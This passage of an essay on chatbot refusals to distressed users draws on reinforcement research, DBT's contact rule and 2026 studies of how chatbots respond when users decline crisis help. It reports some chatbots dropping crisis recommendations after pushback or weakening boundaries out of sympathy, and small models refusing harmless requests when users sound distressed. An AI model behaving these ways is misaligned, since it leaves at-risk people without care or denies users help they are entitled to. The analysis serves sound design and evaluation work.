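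People can lie about facts, and the assistant usually can't check what they say. A team can handle this by asking what would happen if the assistant gave the same answer to everybody likely to make the claim. A few false claims do little harm when the request is for song lyrics, but an unverifiable claim shouldn't change the decision when the request is for instructions that could kill people.

Appeals also reveal mistakes. A retry that happens to succeed helps only the user who made it, but if many users contest the same refusal, a person can review it and correct the decision for everyone, including those who never complained.

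### Checks after the change

A team should measure flips per request before and after the change, using the same requests and number of draws. For a request with a $p$ of 20%, a five-draw vote should reduce the chance that two replies disagree from 32% to 11%. If the drop is much smaller, the draws may not be independent or the labeller may be making mistakes. The draws should cover busy and quiet times, and some should be real regenerations, so that batches and saved results vary as they do for users.

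The second measurement is the success rate of the first retry, the second retry and so on, taken separately for regenerations, rewordings, replies in the same conversation and new conversations. If the rate falls for regenerations but not for rewordings, users have more reason than before to change their wording. The experiments on intermittent reward suggest that the number of retries may take longer to fall than their success rate.

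Wrongful refusals need their own test, because an assistant that refuses everything would pass the other two. Reviewers who don't know whether they are judging the old or new version should check harmless requests for wrongful refusals and harmful requests for wrongful answers. Detecting a rise in wrongful refusals from 5% to 8% takes about 1,060 harmless requests per version if each version gets different requests, and usually fewer if both get the same ones.

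Finally, the team should write several versions of each request to check that the decision changes when a relevant fact is added, but not when only the phrasing or emotion changes. The team has to repeat all these checks whenever the model, hardware or serving software changes, because even Zhao and colleagues' guarantee of identical replies holds only while those stay the same.

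## Answering a user who retries in distress

An assistant can make the same decision for calm and distressed users but send them different replies. When a third message is more desperate than the first, the user may have learned that desperation works, or may be in real danger, or both. The assistant usually can't tell, because it has only the text and can't see the person's face or phone a relative.

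*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025) cites an OpenAI estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users express suicidal plans or intent. That would be about a million people a week, based on the paper's figure of 700 million weekly users in July 2025. An assistant that treats every desperate retry as a tactic will misjudge many of these people.

A behaviour can be a tactic and still be dangerous. *The role of attention in the treatment of attention-maintained self-injurious behavior* (Vollmer, Iwata and colleagues, 1993) describes the treatment of three patients with developmental disabilities who injured themselves severely. Other people's attention kept the behaviour going.

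### Care that doesn't wait for escalation

Vollmer and colleagues tested a treatment called non-contingent reinforcement. The therapist finds out what reward maintains a behaviour, then gives that reward whatever the patient does. As *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* explains, the reward can come at fixed times, at varying times or continuously. The therapist usually also stops giving it in response to the problem behaviour. Patients who hurt themselves to get attention then have less reason to do so, because they get attention anyway.

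*Understanding Self-Restraint in Neurodevelopmental Conditions* describes an experiment in which self-injury increased when attention followed it and fell almost to zero when attention came regardless of behaviour.

This suggests that an assistant should offer attention and practical help from the first reply, and should decide whether to provide the withheld content as if every message had been calm. If a user pleads because pleading brings warmth, offering warmth from the start removes that reason to plead. If the user wants song lyrics, warmth is no substitute, and pleading stops being rewarded only if it can't change the decision. An assistant rarely knows which reward matters to the user, so it needs to do both.

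An assistant can refuse the content every time and still break this rule. Suppose it refuses a first request in one curt sentence, then refuses a third, tearful request with sympathy, options and an offer to help. The user learns that distress gets better treatment. A team can check for this by comparing how much help its assistant offers in first and third refusals. An assistant can also fail by giving in out of sympathy. In Deng and colleagues' simulated conversations, some chatbots weakened their boundaries while trying to be empathetic, and others became rigid and moralizing.

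Therapists can also reward a better way of asking, which they call reinforcement of alternative behaviour. In *Long-term follow-up of telehealth-enabled behavioral treatment for challenging behaviors*, caregivers of boys with fragile X syndrome gave a child attention or a favourite item for 30 seconds, then warned him that his time was almost up. If more time was available, they prompted him to ask for it. If not, they told him when he could have more and encouraged him to do something else until then.

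An assistant can do something similar by responding as fully to "I'm having a terrible night" as to a threat, and by telling users which facts could change its decision. But unlike a child who asks properly, who often gets what he wanted, a user who calmly asks for withheld content is still refused, so the assistant has to offer something else useful.

Vollmer and colleagues wanted an alternative to the more common treatment, which rewards patients for going without the problem behaviour. That treatment would be a poor model for chatbots, because an assistant that helped people only while they stayed calm would give the least help to someone in a crisis.

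None of this is evidence about chatbots. The patients had developmental disabilities, and trained staff had first worked out what was rewarding each patient's behavior. Free attention might also reduce pleading without ending it, just as free food slowed the pecking of Nevin's pigeons but made it harder to disrupt.

### Limiting contact after self-harm

Dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT) is a treatment for people with borderline personality disorder, many of whom harm themselves, and it includes a planned withdrawal of attention. Patients can contact their therapist for coaching between sessions, but for 24 hours after self-harm or a suicide attempt, the therapist has no contact with them outside scheduled sessions. Psychotherapy Academy's *The 24-hour rule in DBT* gives two reasons: contact might reinforce the self-harm, and coaching is meant to help patients find another solution before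 they harm themselves.

At other times DBT makes contact easier. According to Psychotherapy Academy, contact between sessions is a required part of the treatment and doesn't depend on a crisis. *Strategies to Deal With Suicide and Non-suicidal Self-Injury in Borderline Personality Disorder* says that therapists encourage patients to call before they harm themselves, because many find it hard to ask for help and rely on extreme behaviour to get it.

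The rule is contested because an unanswered call might deepen the feelings that led to the self-harm. *Reviewing the availability, efficacy and clinical utility of Telepsychology* found no randomized trials of what phone contact adds to DBT, so there is little evidence to settle the argument. In one study it describes, patients who had more contact between sessions were more likely to stay in treatment and improved more, but patients who were doing well may have called more often.

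A chatbot can't copy the rule, because it lacks nearly everything that makes the rule defensible:

- **Consent.** DBT begins only after the patient signs an agreement that includes its rules, according to The Carlat Report's *Dialectical behavior therapy a primer*. Chatbot users have agreed to no such plan.
- **Assessment.** A DBT therapist faced with suicidal thoughts first assesses the patient's intent to die, as *Psychotherapy for suicidal patients with borderline personality disorder* explains. A chatbot can ask, but it can't examine the person or check the answer.
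- **Other support.** Weekly sessions continue during the 24 hours, whereas the chatbot may be the only one the user is talking to.
- **Age.** Therapists don't apply the rule to adolescents, and a chatbot may not know that it is talking to one.

Therapists can also repair the damage afterwards. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) interviewed a clinician for *Beyond the Single Turn* whose clients often felt betrayed when she had to act on their suicidal intent. She hoped to rebuild their trust over time but doubted that an AI could. A chatbot can safely borrow only the help that DBT offers before a crisis.

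### When the user turns down help

In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. They reported the results that October in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. Each conversation began with a simulated user disclosing suicidal thoughts at one of three levels of severity. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, such as a crisis line or a trusted person, the user declined, up to ten times. The user then changed the subject to medieval history.

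All the chatbots recommended outside help, and in 99.7% of conversations they did so in the first reply. They differed widely in how long they persisted when the user refused. Claude Opus 5.5 kept recommending help through an average of 0.01 refusals, and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. In 27.4% of all conversations, the chatbot was still recommending help after the tenth refusal.

| Chatbot | Still recommending help after the user declined ten times | Replies asking about safety | Replies asking what stood in the way of getting help | Recommended help again after the subject changed |
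|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 97.0% | 1.6% | 89.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.7% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 54.7% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.0% | 79.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 76.0% |

The second and last columns give shares of conversations. The middle two give shares of the replies sent while the user was declining.

A chatbot could get a low persistence score without abandoning the user, because the script stopped counting at the first reply without a recommendation. A chatbot that paused for one turn got the same score as one that gave up. Opus 5.5 asked about the user's safety in every reply at this stage, and it recommended help again in about three-quarters of conversations once the subject had changed. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored high even though it almost never asked whether the user was safe, so a high score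 doesn't guarantee good care.

If a chatbot drops an unwelcome recommendation after a user objects, the user's relief may make them more likely to object again. This reward may also be intermittent. If GPT-6 Luna had the same chance of repeating its recommendation each time, that chance would be about 85%, because 0.85 multiplied by itself ten times is close to 20.7%. Luna would then drop the recommendation after about one objection in seven. This is an inference from scripted messages, since the study didn't observe real users learning to push back.

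Repeating the same response may drive people away instead. One user told Tang and colleagues that advice to see a doctor felt infantilizing. Another avoided crisis lines because she worried about her privacy and about police coming to her door. A third moved to Gemini after refusals from ChatGPT. Sending the same phone number again would have addressed none of these concerns, though only six users gave interviews, so their accounts don't show how common such reactions are.

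A better response to "no" is to ask what makes getting help difficult. Nepal and colleagues note that suicide prevention courses teach ordinary people to do this. Yet only 173 of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help (2.0%) asked about barriers. A clinician in Tang and colleagues' study suggested offering the person a choice, such as whether to call or text a crisis line. With replies like these, a chatbot can keep discussing outside help after the user pushes back, without repeating the same message.

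The chatbots responded modestly to severity, recommending help for 1.26 more refusals when the user stated an intent to act than when the user passively wished to be dead. Chatbots that stopped sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, which works against connecting the user with other people. In all five pairs of consecutive versions, the newer one persisted less. Nepal and colleagues can't say why, and they don't claim to know how much persistence is best. They tested the models without the instructions and safety layers that consumer apps may add.

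### Whether the manner of a refusal does harm

Ni and Yang argue that a chatbot can harm a distressed user by suddenly cutting off a conversation that had felt supportive. They call this "abrupt refusal secondary harm" and expect it to cause shame, feelings of abandonment and reluctance to seek help again. They propose that the assistant explain its limits early, acknowledge the user's feelings, say which rule applies and offer a few safe options.

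The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. It consists of one user's social media post, comments from earlier research, and theories about how people react when a therapist withdraws. Ni and Yang call their argument a viewpoint and a design hypothesis, and they want trials to check whether the gentler process keeps people in dangerous conversations longer.

Tang and colleagues' survey found more mixed results. They asked 32 users and 21 mental health professionals to rate examples of refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users' ratings averaged 3.64 and professionals' 4.07, both close to the neutral score of 4. Most of the examples came from complaints in the news and on Reddit, so a more representative selection might have scored higher. Ratings of short-term effects averaged 3.49, compared with 4.07 for long-term effects. One user was angry when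 ChatGPT told him to seek help but later thought it had been right.

Softer wording isn't always kinder. Another user said that blunt refusals had made her feel ashamed, but she came to prefer them because gentle changes of subject hid what was happening.

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 200 harmful prompts to examine how 16 models phrase refusals. Refusals about suicide and self-harm showed the most empathy and the least disapproval of any category, but around 40% of them still described what the user wanted as wrong. Clinical guidance recommends a non-judgmental attitude, partly because people who think about harming themselves often already feel ashamed. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in over 90% of their refusals, but those from early 2026 apologized in 0 to 4%.

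Li and colleagues studied only the models' wording, so they can't say whether a judgmental refusal makes anyone feel worse or try again. A team can measure how much its own assistant's tone varies by labelling disapproval and empathy in the repeated draws it already collects. A request with a $p$ of 0 could still get a kind refusal on one try and a scolding on the next, which would give the user a reason to retry even though the assistant never provides the content.

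### One request over three tries

Suppose a man asks an assistant how much of a common medicine would kill an adult. The assistant has a fixed policy of not giving the figure. The man asks twice more, sounding more distressed each time.

| Try | What he adds | The figure | The rest of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing | Withheld | Explains the limit without blame, asks directly whether he is thinking about suicide, and offers a crisis line and help with contacting someone |
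| Second | He is desperate and won't call a crisis line | Withheld | Acknowledges how bad he feels, asks what puts him off calling, and suggests another way to reach a person |
| Third | He will harm himself tonight unless he gets the figure | Withheld | Takes the threat seriously, asks whether he is safe now, and urges him to call emergency services and get someone to stay with him |

The third reply is more urgent because he has said what he intends to do, not because he sounds more upset. If he had calmly stated the same intention in his first message, he should have got the same reply then. A team can test whether a chatbot does this by sending the same disclosure in calm and desperate wording, on first and later tries, and comparing the replies.

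If he made the threat as a tactic, he got no figure, only the concern that a calm disclosure would also have brought. He could have died if the threat was real and the chatbot had ignored it.

Some new facts should change the reply completely. If he says, however calmly, that he has already taken the tablets, the assistant should tell him to contact emergency services or a poison centre immediately. Specialists there can assess the dose, so he still doesn't need the figure from a chatbot. If he explains that he wants to keep the medicine away from a toddler, the assistant can help him store it safely. If he says he is a pharmacist, the assistant should still withhold the figure, because it can't verify the claim and a pharmacist has other sources.

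Facts can also make an assistant more cautious. It might normally discuss the risks of a medicine in detail but withhold some of that detail from someone who has just said he wants to die. It should withhold only information that could help him hurt himself. Miao and colleagues found that distress made two small models refuse more harmless requests. Users who lose ordinary help whenever they admit to feeling desperate may learn to hide it.

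The grief of the woman planning a funeral is no reason to treat her request for lyrics as dangerous. The assistant can offer condolences and help with the service as soon as she mentions the funeral, and decide whether to provide the lyrics based only on the copyright facts.
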